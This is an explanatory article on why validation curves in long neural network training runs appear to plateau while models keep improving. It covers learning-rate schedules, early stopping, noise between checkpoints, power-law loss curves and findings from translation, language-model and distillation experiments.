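# Late validation gains in long training runs with decaying learning rates

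## Validation curves, learning rates and schedules

Training a neural network consists of making a long series of small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At intervals during training, engineers test the model on examples kept out of training and plot the results as a validation curve. In a long run, this curve typically improves steeply at first and then more and more slowly, until it reaches a plateau, where it looks level. Often the model would still improve if the run continued, even when its validation score has not visibly changed for days.

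*Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (Popel and Bojar, 2018) described the problem for machine translation. Popel and Bojar trained the Transformer, a then-new network design that most language models now use, to translate from English to Czech. They reported that on large datasets such models rarely converge or begin to overfit, and that the learning curves "never fully flatten". With 58 million sentence pairs and eight graphics processors (GPUs), translation quality was still rising after a week. There was therefore no obvious point at which to stop and compare two models, and they chose to publish whole curves instead of final scores. Reading such a curve correctly requires knowing how a training step works and what sets its size.

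### The training step

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, on one example or on average over many. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that show how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent uses these slopes to move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass over all the training data for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it instead from a batch, a small random sample of examples:

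$$g_t = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla f_i(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for a batch of $b$ examples, $f_i$ for the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales each update. The chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an example of how much batches reduce computation. Training the image classifier ResNet-50 for 90 passes over 1.28 million images, in batches of 256, takes 450,000 steps. If each step used the exact gradient over all the images, the same number of steps would take 450,000 passes, or 5,000 times the computation.

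A batch gradient is correct on average, but each one is noisy because the batch is a random sample of the data. The variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. Early in training the noise matters little because the true gradient is large. Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so with a constant learning rate the parameters keep jittering around the minimum.

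An exception is a model that can fit every training example exactly, because the gradient of each example is then zero at the minimum and there is no gradient noise. Large classifiers that train for many passes over the same data come close to this state. A language model that passes once over an enormous body of text does not, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, so its gradient noise persists to the end of the run.

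Most language models are trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), a refinement of SGD that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. The first average smooths the direction of the step, and the second scales the step separately for each parameter. The learning rate still multiplies the result.

An epoch is one complete pass over the training data. In Popel and Bojar's eight-GPU run, each GPU processed 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, or about 12,000 in total. The training data contained 992 million tokens, so an epoch took about 83,000 steps, or 15 hours. Every hour the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that step. The validation curve is a line connecting the separate scores of these checkpoints.

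### Held-out data, losses and metrics

Practitioners divide their data into three parts. They compute gradients on the training data, use the validation data to compare settings and decide when to stop, and save the test data for the final evaluation. *Regularization*, a set of course notes from McGill University, states that one never trains on the validation data. A separate test set is still necessary because each choice based on the validation score fits the model slightly to the validation data, even without training on them. *Deep Learning with Python*, a Manning textbook, describes this as information leaking from the validation data into the model. Popel and Bojar used news texts from a 2013 translation competition for their curves and kept the 2017 texts for comparing their best model with other systems.

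A validation curve can show a loss or a task metric. For language models, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better, but the lowest possible loss is above zero because language is never fully predictable. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a final training loss of roughly 1.7 for a language model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 18 percent for the correct token.

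Task metrics more closely measure what users want. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. BLEU, the usual automatic score in translation research, rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human reference translation.

Losses and metrics don't always move together. If a model choosing between two answers raises its probability for the right one from 60 to 90 percent, its loss on that example falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but its accuracy stays the same because it had already picked the right answer. A few confident mistakes can also raise the average loss while accuracy holds steady. When one measure plateaus, another measure of the same checkpoints may therefore still be changing.

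### Learning rates and their schedules

If the learning rate is too high, each step overshoots and the loss can grow without limit, while a rate that is too low makes training slow. No single value suits a whole run, because large steps make faster progress early on and small steps reduce the jitter later. Most runs therefore follow a schedule, a rule that sets the learning rate at each step.

Nearly all learning rate schedules for language models start with a warmup, during which the rate rises from near zero to its peak. A new network's parameters are random and its first gradients are unreliable, so full-sized steps at that stage can destabilize training. Schedules differ in what follows the warmup and in whether they require knowing the horizon, which is the planned total number of training steps.

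| Schedule | Learning rate after the warmup | Horizon needed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Stays at its peak | No |
| Step | Stays level, then drops by a set factor, once or several times | Yes, if the drops come at fixed fractions of the run; no, if an engineer decides on each drop as training goes on |
| Cosine | Follows half a cosine wave down: slowly, then quickly, then slowly again | Yes |
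| Linear | Falls in a straight line | Yes |
| Inverse square-root decay | Falls in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, so ever more slowly | No |
| Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) | Stays at its peak for most of the run, then falls in a short cooldown | Not until the cooldown begins |

Google's *Learning rate*, a page of the company's guide to tuning neural networks, traces the complicated step schedules in many papers to manual adjustments. Someone would start a run with a simple schedule, wait until performance seemed to stagnate, then pause the run and change the learning rate by hand. They took a flat curve as a signal to continue training with smaller steps. Newer step schedules are often fixed in advance. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses one for language models that holds the peak rate for 80 percent of the run, then drops to about a third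 of the peak for the next 10 percent and a tenth of the peak for the rest.

Google recommends linear or cosine decay as a default, and cosine decay was long the standard choice for language models. Its drawback is that the learning rate at any step depends on when the run is due to end. The midpoint of a long cosine run is not equivalent to the end of a run half as long, because the shorter run would already have lowered its learning rate. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tuned separate cosine runs of several lengths for a language model with 150 million parameters, and compared their final losses with those of a single long cosine run at the same points. At the intermediate points, the long run's loss was well above that of the shorter runs. Its validation curve therefore understated what the same amount of training could have achieved under a schedule that ended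 there. For a similar reason, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which compares checkpoints within a run, uses a constant rate after the warmup.

WSD puts off the decision about the horizon. *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small language models, gave the schedule its name, and large projects have since taken it up. The cooldown varies in length:

- 13 percent of the training tokens in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil-first language model;
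- 20 percent in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), over 25 trillion tokens;
- 25 percent in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), over 20 trillion.

*Power Scheduler* (2024) notes that the learning rate in the constant phase does not depend on the length of the run, so engineers can start a cooldown at any time and use the result to decide whether to stop. But Meterez and colleagues call WSD only "nearly-anytime". Anyone who wants to train further after a cooldown has to go back to a checkpoint from the constant phase and later run another cooldown.

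Ignoring warmup, nine tenths of the way through a run that decays to zero, a linear schedule is at 10 percent of its peak learning rate and a cosine schedule is at about 2.5 percent, while a WSD schedule with a cooldown over the last tenth is still at its peak. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares the three schedules on a model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The WSD run had a higher loss throughout its constant phase, but its loss dropped rapidly once the decay began and finished at essentially the same validation loss as the other two. Anyone comparing the runs shortly before the cooldown would have ranked WSD last. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the constant phase of a large run often lasts for weeks or even months, so there is a long period in which someone could misjudge a WSD run this way.

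### Early stopping and overfitting

The habit of stopping at a plateau comes from training for many epochs on a limited dataset, where it made sense because the network can overfit. It begins to memorise the examples, including their errors and accidental details, and its training loss keeps falling while its performance on new data stalls or gets worse. Dive into Deep Learning's *Learning Rate Scheduling* gives a small example in which LeNet, an early image classifier, trains for 30 epochs on pictures of clothing at a constant learning rate. Its test accuracy stalls while its training accuracy keeps rising, and it ends with 94.4 percent accuracy on the training pictures and 87.7 percent on the test pictures.

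Early stopping is the classic remedy for overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* gives the textbook form, which checks the validation error after each epoch and ends the run when the error has not fallen by more than some small amount for a given number of epochs, called the patience. This makes sense when some labels are wrong, because networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first, and stopping then keeps them from fitting the mislabelled ones. When the labels are clean and the classes are truly separable, early stopping tends to improve accuracy little, though it still saves computing time.

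The rule rests on the assumption that validation error falls to a minimum and then rises through overfitting. If so, a pause in improvement means that the minimum is close or already past, and stopping loses little. But a pause triggers the rule whatever its cause. When Popel and Bojar tried it on their translation models, runs that differed only in their random seed stopped at very different times.

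The assumption is weakest for runs that use each example about once. Komatsuzaki (2019) argued for this way of training in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, when it was still unusual. GPT had been trained for 100 epochs and BERT for 40. Komatsuzaki trained a model with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps twice, once with ten passes over 45 million tokens and once with a single pass over 450 million. The single-pass run matched the other run's best loss within 20,000 steps and showed no overfitting. Komatsuzaki also observed that the average training loss over recent batches was close to the test loss, as expected, since the model had not trained on those batches before.

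Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, makes the argument more precise. If each batch is a fresh sample from the same source as the test data, independent of the current parameters, then the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss. SGD is therefore directly minimising the test loss, which early stopping is meant to keep low. On a second pass, the batches are no longer independent of the parameters, because the parameters already depend on the repeated examples. Training can then lower the training loss by making the model more certain of each recorded answer, even where the true answer is uncertain.

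The argument does not guarantee that every step lowers the test loss, since noise can still raise it for a while. It also does not cover a validation set from a different source. Repetition does not always lead to overfitting right away. Popel and Bojar, for example, went through their larger dataset 18 times without reaching convergence. But if a run uses its data only once, repeated examples cannot explain a flat validation curve. The model may be too small to learn more, or it may still be learning, with gains that are too small to see or are hidden by the noise of a high learning rate.

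## Training runs that kept improving after their curves looked flat

Popel and Bojar trained two translation models with the same design, settings and hardware that differed only in their training data. One had stopped improving after two days, while the other was still improving after eleven.

### Translation from English to Czech

The larger dataset held 58 million sentence pairs, nearly all of them from CzEng, a collection of English texts with Czech translations. For the smaller dataset, Popel and Bojar replaced that edition of CzEng with an older one, which left 16 million pairs and about 40 percent as many words. Each model trained on eight GeForce GTX 1080 Ti gaming GPUs. The learning rate rose for the first 16,000 steps, or just under three hours, and then decayed with the inverse square root of the step number. Training ran at 5,600 steps an hour, so the learning rate was about a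 quarter of its peak after two days and an eighth after eight days.

For the first eight hours, the smaller dataset gave slightly better translations, perhaps because the older edition was cleaner. The model trained on it reached about 25.5 BLEU after two days (ten epochs) and did not improve over the next week. The model trained on the larger dataset was clearly ahead after two days and had passed 26.5 BLEU after eight days. It had still not converged after about eleven days (18 epochs).

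This late progress was slow. In a related experiment with the larger dataset, Popel and Bojar found that a model trained on eight GPUs took 40 hours to rise above 25.6 BLEU and stay there. It then took about six more days to reach just over 26.5, gaining roughly 0.15 BLEU a day, or 0.006 per hourly checkpoint. Scores fluctuated by much more than that between neighbouring checkpoints.

The barely visible daily gains added up. On the texts of the 2017 translation competition, the model trained for eight days scored 23.8 BLEU, one point above the winning system's 22.8. Six days of these gains raised the score by about as much as that lead, though the comparison is rough because the gain and the lead were measured on different texts.

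The model took 56 hours to pass 25.6 BLEU with six GPUs and 203 hours with two. With one GPU, it had not clearly passed that score when Popel and Bojar ended the run after 25 days. By then it had processed over nine billion tokens, more than three times as many as the eight-GPU run needed to pass 25.6. The model and data were the same in every run, but the single-GPU run used batches an eighth the size of the eight-GPU run's, so its gradients were much noisier. This noise probably explains the difference, but that is unproven because Popel and Bojar had not tuned the learning rate for each number of GPUs. Someone who saw only the single-GPU curve could easily have mistaken 25.6 for the model's best possible score.

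Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints reduces the fluctuation in BLEU between checkpoints. In runs on six GPUs, Popel and Bojar averaged the last 8 or 16 hourly checkpoints and got a smoother curve that was usually about 0.2 BLEU higher. In some setups the gain exceeded 1 BLEU. Averaging eight checkpoints took about five minutes, while the eight-GPU run needed more than a day of late training to gain 0.2 BLEU.

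Popel and Bojar published whole learning curves partly to make comparisons fairer. Many translation papers of the time gave only the number of days or steps, without saying how close a model was to convergence, so a difference between two models could reflect how far each had been trained. Giving both models the same number of steps does not fully solve this, since the more complex one might have overtaken the other later. The ranking of Popel and Bojar's own datasets reversed during training. On eight GPUs, anyone comparing them within the first eight hours would have preferred the smaller dataset. On two GPUs, the smaller dataset kept a slight lead for two days but was clearly behind after eight days. Whole curves at least let readers see whether scores are still changing, though Popel and Bojar conceded that this does not rule out premature judgments.

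The smaller dataset was also a poor guide to when training on the larger one would plateau. Léon Bottou, a leading researcher on SGD, had advised in 2012 that training should take about as many epochs to plateau on a large dataset as on a small one. Here, training plateaued after about ten epochs on the smaller dataset but had not plateaued after 18 on the larger one.

The main comparison uses one eight-GPU run per dataset, with no repeats from different random seeds. The two-GPU experiments give it some support, because the ranking of the datasets reversed there too, and training on the larger one was still producing gains after 20 days.

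### Language models past the compute-optimal point

In 2022, a team at DeepMind calculated how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a language model's size and its training data. The result was about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained with it. A small model can keep improving past that ratio, although a larger model would make better use of the same computation. Developers often train small models past it anyway because they are cheaper to run. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 language models. Among models with 1 to 10 billion parameters that use every parameter for every token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter.

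Meta (2024) reported training two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. About 200 billion tokens would have been compute-optimal for the smaller model, but Meta trained it on up to 15 trillion. It reported that both models "continued to improve log-linearly", meaning that each doubling of the data brought a similar gain. The announcement doesn't include a curve or the size of the gain.

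*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contrasts the smaller models with the largest in the family, which had 405 billion parameters and was close to compute-optimal at 15.6 trillion tokens. It also reports that, at the end of training, Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero, averaged checkpoints from this phase and raised the share of high-quality text. Any improvement at the very end may therefore come partly from the better data or the falling learning rate.

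Huang and colleagues report the kind of figures that Meta left out, though for much smaller models. They studied a modified Transformer and trained ordinary ones for comparison. The table shows results for one of these ordinary Transformers, with 134 million parameters. The data ratios in the table exclude the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each amount of data and used a WSD schedule with a cooldown over the last 20 percent of training, so every loss comes from a model that had finished its cooldown.

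| Training tokens per parameter | Validation loss | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.6927 | |
| 25 | 2.5999 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 2.5281 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 2.4685 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 2.4234 | 0.045 |
| 400 | 2.3890 | 0.034 |

The gain from each doubling was between a sixth and a quarter smaller than the one before, so the gains shrink somewhat faster than Meta's description suggests. They are still far too large to be explained by the random seed. Huang and colleagues ran three seeds at 12.5 and at 100 tokens per parameter, and the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.0014. The gain from the last doubling is about 25 times that. A second pass over the largest dataset lowered the loss by another 0.028, and two more passes lowered it by 0.021.

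*Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports a slightly larger gain. An ordinary Transformer with 238 million parameters had a perplexity of 14.65 after training on 12.5 billion tokens and 12.15 after 100 billion, or about 400 tokens per parameter. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by 0.19 over three doublings. As in Popel and Bojar's experiments, longer training changed which model did better. Hyperloop, a more compact design that reuses its layers, beat the ordinary Transformer at 12.5 billion tokens, with a perplexity of 14.40, but was slightly worse at 100 billion, with 12.19. The final difference is small enough to be chance, since there is only one result for each model and amount of data.

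Late gains in the loss are regular enough to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) fitted curves to the results of small training runs and used them to predict the validation loss of a much larger one. The larger model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal amount, while the small runs used one three-hundredth of the compute. If the larger model had stopped improving partway through training, the predicted loss would have been too low.

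Benchmark scores are less encouraging. *EvoLM* (2025) covers models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 320 billion tokens. Their scores rose steadily at first, but the gains shrank rapidly beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The 4-billion-parameter model had levelled off by 320 billion tokens, or only 80 per parameter.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that benchmark results kept improving up to 400 tokens per parameter. They measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answers on 109 tasks. Scores that only count right answers can miss changes in this probability, so the choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. The models and data also differed, which may explain another part.

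Some developers have continued training much further than any of these experiments did. *Introducing LFM2.5* reports that Liquid AI extended the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, or more than 23,000 tokens per parameter. The company also expanded the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, so the published scores cannot show how much the extra 18 trillion tokens contributed.

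### Patient distillation

The best-known experiments with very long training in image classification use knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large teacher network. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 student on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, for up to 9,600 epochs, compared with about 90 in a standard run. They did a separate run with a cosine schedule for each training length, so each final result comes from a run whose learning rate had fully decayed.

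Accuracy was 78.00 percent after 90 epochs, 80.30 after 300, 81.54 after 1,200, 82.18 after 4,800 and 82.31 after 9,600. The last doubling added 0.13 points, or 65 of the 50,000 test pictures. Beyer and colleagues reported one result for each length, and a different random seed could plausibly move the score by that much.

The gain of 0.64 points between 1,200 and 4,800 epochs is harder to dismiss, because another group found similar gains. In *VanillaKD* (2023), a ResNet-50 with a different teacher improved from 82.35 to 83.08 percent over the same range, and a small vision Transformer improved from 83.79 to 84.33 percent.

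Longer training helped only under certain conditions. In the successful runs, the software cropped each picture at random, blended it with another, and gave the result to both the student and the teacher. The student therefore rarely received the same input twice, much like a language model trained on each text once. Beyer and colleagues also tried computing the teacher's output once for each picture and reusing it. Accuracy then peaked at 78.11 percent after 1,200 epochs and fell to 76.95 percent after 9,600. The student also got worse in the longest runs when it was trained on the original labels without a teacher.

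Beyer and colleagues warned that relatively short runs can be deceptive about which method is best. After 30 epochs, blending the pictures gave 73.89 percent accuracy, against 74.95 percent for cropping alone, but from 300 epochs onward, blending was better.

The longest training run used a set of 1,020 flower photographs. Accuracy on test pictures rose from 92.83 percent after 10,000 epochs to 95.54 after 100,000 and 96.93 after a million. On a set of pet photographs, accuracy nearly stopped improving once the student model had caught up with its teacher, which scored 91.03 percent. The student scored 90.98 percent after 10,000 epochs and 91.06 after 30,000. It plateaued because it was trained only to copy the teacher.

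Training for longer was also an inefficient way to gain accuracy. In *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023), a student model with a newer design and about a tenth more parameters reached 83.1 percent after 300 epochs, more than Beyer and colleagues' best ResNet-50 reached after 9,600 epochs.

The advantage of having a teacher does not seem to carry over to long language-model training runs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that distillation gives the same result as ordinary training on the same large number of tokens if the teacher suits the student, and a worse result if the teacher is poorly chosen.

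### The size of late gains

These runs differ greatly in length, so the gain from doubling a run's length is a more useful measure than the gain per day or epoch. The table gives the average gain per doubling over a late stretch of training.

| Model | Stretch | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model, larger dataset (Popel and Bojar) | 40 hours to 8 days | About 0.4 BLEU |
| Language model, 134 million parameters (Huang and colleagues) | 200 to 400 tokens per parameter | 0.034 in loss |
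| Language model, 238 million parameters (*Hyperloop Transformers*) | 12.5 to 100 billion tokens | 0.06 in loss |
| ResNet-50 student (Beyer and colleagues) | 4,800 to 9,600 epochs | 0.13 points of accuracy |
| ResNet-50 student (*VanillaKD*) | 1,200 to 4,800 epochs | 0.37 points of accuracy |

Each doubling raised the BLEU score, or lowered the loss or the share of wrong answers, by 0.7 to 2.4 percent in relative terms. The measures are not strictly comparable, but a typical late gain is roughly one or two percent per doubling. Extending a run by only a tenth should give a small fraction of that.

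When gains are this small, it matters whether a second run would also show them. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores of runs that differ only in their random seed. It describes this as too expensive to measure at large scale and proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. Popel and Bojar saw this kind of variation in their curves. It can show whether a late rise is larger than the fluctuations within the run, but another run might still have ended higher or lower.

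A series of runs of different sizes and lengths gives better protection against being misled by one lucky result, because that result would stand out from the trend. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* uses 104 models for this purpose. Meta's announcement of Llama 3 mentions no repeated runs, so the best support for its claim of steady improvement up to 15 trillion tokens is the regular gains in smaller models.

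## Why steady small gains look like a plateau

Late in these runs, validation scores improved by roughly one or two percent with each doubling of training. But engineers usually plot these scores against steps or days, which makes such a steady improvement look flat for most of the curve.

### The power-law curve

Once the first, fast phase of training is over, a power law describes many learning curves well:

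$$L(t) = E + A\,t^{-a}$$

The validation loss after $t$ training steps is $L(t)$, and $E$ is the lowest loss the model could reach on this data, however long it trained. The excess loss, $L(t) - E$, equals $A\,t^{-a}$, where the positive constant $A$ sets the height of the loss curve above $E$ and the positive exponent $a$ sets how fast the curve falls.

Doubling the number of steps multiplies the excess loss by $2^{-a}$, whatever the starting point. If $a$ is 0.3, this factor is 0.81, so each doubling removes 19 percent of the excess loss, whether it takes the run from 1,000 steps to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Taking logarithms gives

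$$\log(L(t) - E) = \log A - a \log t,$$

which is a straight line with slope $-a$ when both axes are logarithmic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local description of measured curves and not as a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between one range of training and another.

An exponent of 0.3 is realistic for language models. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites values of 0.28 and 0.37 from two analyses of the models behind the Chinchilla rule. Its own fits to four models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, gave 0.31 to 0.37. In Huang and colleagues' series of doublings, each gain was on average 22 percent smaller than the one before, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.36.

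The next table shows a run with $a = 0.3$ and an excess loss of 1.0 after 1,000 steps. The last column gives the rate of improvement at each point, which is $a$ times the excess loss divided by the number of steps so far.

| Training steps | Excess loss | Gain per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.00075 |
| 200,000 | 0.20 | 0.00031 |
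| 400,000 | 0.17 | 0.00012 |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, the excess loss falls to a quarter of its value, but the gain per 1,000 steps falls to 1/400 of its value. The curve therefore looks flat long before the excess loss is small. Halving the excess loss always takes about ten times as many steps as the run has already had.

Plotting a longer run does not make the late gains easier to see, because a power law has the same shape at every scale. If the horizontal axis runs from one percent of the run to its end, the right-hand half of the plot contains only 8 percent of the total drop, whether the run has 10,000 steps or ten million.

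The power-law run in the table still has an excess loss of 0.25 when its gains have slowed to 0.00075 per 1,000 steps. If the excess loss instead fell exponentially, halving every 10,000 steps, for example, it would be only about 0.01 when gains slowed to that rate, and it would be reasonable to treat the flat curve as finished.

### Noise between checkpoints

Suppose an engineer evaluates this run every 1,000 steps, and each measured loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. At 100,000 steps, the true gain from one evaluation to the next is 0.00075, or about a twenty-seventh of that standard deviation. If the errors are independent, about 49 percent of the evaluations will look worse than the one before, compared with 50 percent in a run that had stopped learning. Yet the next 100,000 steps lower the loss by 0.047, more than twice the standard deviation of the error.

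Averaging neighbouring scores makes the trend visible. The mean of 25 independent evaluations has a standard error of 0.004, a fifth of the error of a single evaluation. The true difference between the mean score for steps 101,000 to 125,000 and the mean for steps 126,000 to 150,000 is 0.014, and the standard error of the measured difference is just under 0.006. The improvement is therefore about two and a half standard errors, although hardly any pair of neighbouring checkpoints would have shown it.

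Some of the noise in validation scores comes from gradient noise, which makes the parameters jitter. The rest comes from the validation data, which are only a sample of the text or images the model might process. Averaging scores over many checkpoints reduces the effect of the jitter, provided the checkpoints are far enough apart for their errors to be nearly independent. It also reduces sampling error if each evaluation uses new examples.

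A larger validation set reduces only sampling error. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a set four times as large halves it. If the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3, a sample of 22,500 independent tokens gives an error of 0.02, and an error of 0.002 takes 2.25 million. Real text takes more tokens because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

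Most engineers use the same validation set at every checkpoint. Sampling error then distorts the trend less, because unusually hard examples in the set raise the whole curve by a similar amount. A larger set still smooths the curve somewhat, because a small parameter change helps some examples and hurts others, and these effects cancel better over more examples. A change that makes the model worse on nearly every example remains visible however large the set is. Neither reusing the same set nor enlarging it removes the noise floor, which is the constant extra loss that persists while the learning rate is high.

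Smoothing should also suit the shape of the curve. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss on each training batch, which in a single-pass run is a noisy estimate of the validation loss. The noise made curve fits unstable, so the paper replaces the loss at step $t$ with the average from step $t/1.2$ to step $t$. This window covers about 170 steps at step 1,000 and 17,000 at step 100,000. On a power law with an exponent of 0.3, it overstates the excess loss by about 3 percent at every step, so the slope on logarithmic axes is unchanged. A fixed-length window would either distort the early part of the curve or leave too much noise in the late part.

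### Loss deceleration

Mircea and colleagues used these smoothed curves to study when language models' loss starts to improve more slowly. They trained six models, with 14 to 472 million parameters, for 262,144 steps each on batches of half a million tokens. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then stayed constant until the end. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve had two nearly straight stretches joined by a fairly abrupt bend, which they call loss deceleration. The table shows four of the six models.

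| Parameters | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Final loss | Fall in loss per doubling after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 0.9% |
| 78 million | 5,900 | 3.38 | 3.15 | 1.4% |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 1.6% |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 2.80 | 2.4% |

Before the bend, each doubling had lowered the loss by 11 to 15 percent. The bend came about 2 percent of the way through the run. On ordinary axes, the same curves would drop steeply at the left edge and then look almost level for the rest of the run, even though the largest model's loss fell by another 0.36 over that stretch. Two public models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, slowed in the same way after 3,700 and 4,600 steps.

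The slopes after the bend can't be compared directly with an exponent of 0.3, because Mircea and colleagues set the lowest possible loss to zero in their fits and so measured the fall in total loss, not excess loss. If $a$ is 0.3, a run with an excess loss of 0.25 above a floor of 2.5 has a slope of only about 0.027 on their axes, which is within the 0.013 to 0.035 range they found. A floor can therefore explain much of why the slopes are so shallow, though on its own it would bend the curve gradually, not abruptly.

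To find out what changes at the bend, Mircea and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens. They compared each token's loss at one step with its loss at twice that step, and calculated how much of the change cancelled out in the average:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

Here $\Delta \ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$. $D$ is 0 if all tokens improve together and 1 if the improvements and setbacks cancel exactly. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself made the average improvement ten times smaller. The typical size of the change on a single token shrank only by a factor of 1.5. The model was still changing a great deal, but setbacks on some tokens cancelled nearly all the improvement on others. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning.

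They trace the cancellation to the gradients of different tokens, which increasingly point in opposite directions. Their measurements support this link. In larger models, which slow down less, a smaller share of the change cancelled out. It is not yet known why the gradients become so opposed at this stage.

The bend also appeared in repeat runs with a cosine schedule, so the constant learning rate did not cause it. However, the final loss was lower in those runs, at 2.69 instead of 2.80 for the largest model. A falling learning rate could therefore remove part of the loss along the level stretch.

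### Rare patterns

One explanation for the long tail of small gains is that the model learns common patterns first and then increasingly rare ones. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical model. It assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills or facts, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not.

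In the model, the $k$-th most common quantum matters for a share $p_k$ of the examples, and this share falls as a power of $k$. The network learns the quanta in order of frequency, and each one lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After $n$ quanta, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all those still missing:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L - E \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

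The positive number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the quanta become rare. If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, then after $t$ steps the network has learned a number of quanta proportional to $t^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Substituting this for $n$ gives the power-law curve, with exponent $a = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required a small network to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the hundredth subtask was about 630 times rarer than the most common one, and the predicted exponent was 0.29. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped quickly, and the drops came at different times. Averaged over all subtasks, the loss fell smoothly, roughly as the power law predicts.

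The power law follows mathematically from these assumptions, but it is a conjecture that they hold for language. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that such tokens depend on several quanta, but they also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model also mispredicts the speed of learning, usually underestimating the exponent for training steps.

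Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens without decaying the learning rate, and recorded its loss on individual validation tokens throughout. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, fell within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. A given token's loss fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The loss fell early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer. The distribution of these times was enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss was falling at each step.

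The tokens that the model learned late were, on average, rarer in the training data or predictable only from a long stretch of preceding text. The model learned tokens from general web pages, books and papers early, and tokens from code last. Late in training, the loss on most tokens has therefore already had its main drop, so the average loss barely moves while the model learns the rest. Separate validation curves for rare words or for code could show progress that is hard to see in the overall curve.

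Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with a curve that has a single main step, so their method partly builds in the pattern they report. Two experiments make their account more convincing. In one, they trained a small model on artificial arithmetic problems, with equal numbers at each of ten difficulty levels. The loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, which suggests that the mix of easy and hard material shapes the curve. In the other, they gave a language model more of the texts whose tokens it was about to learn, and its validation loss fell 11 percent faster.

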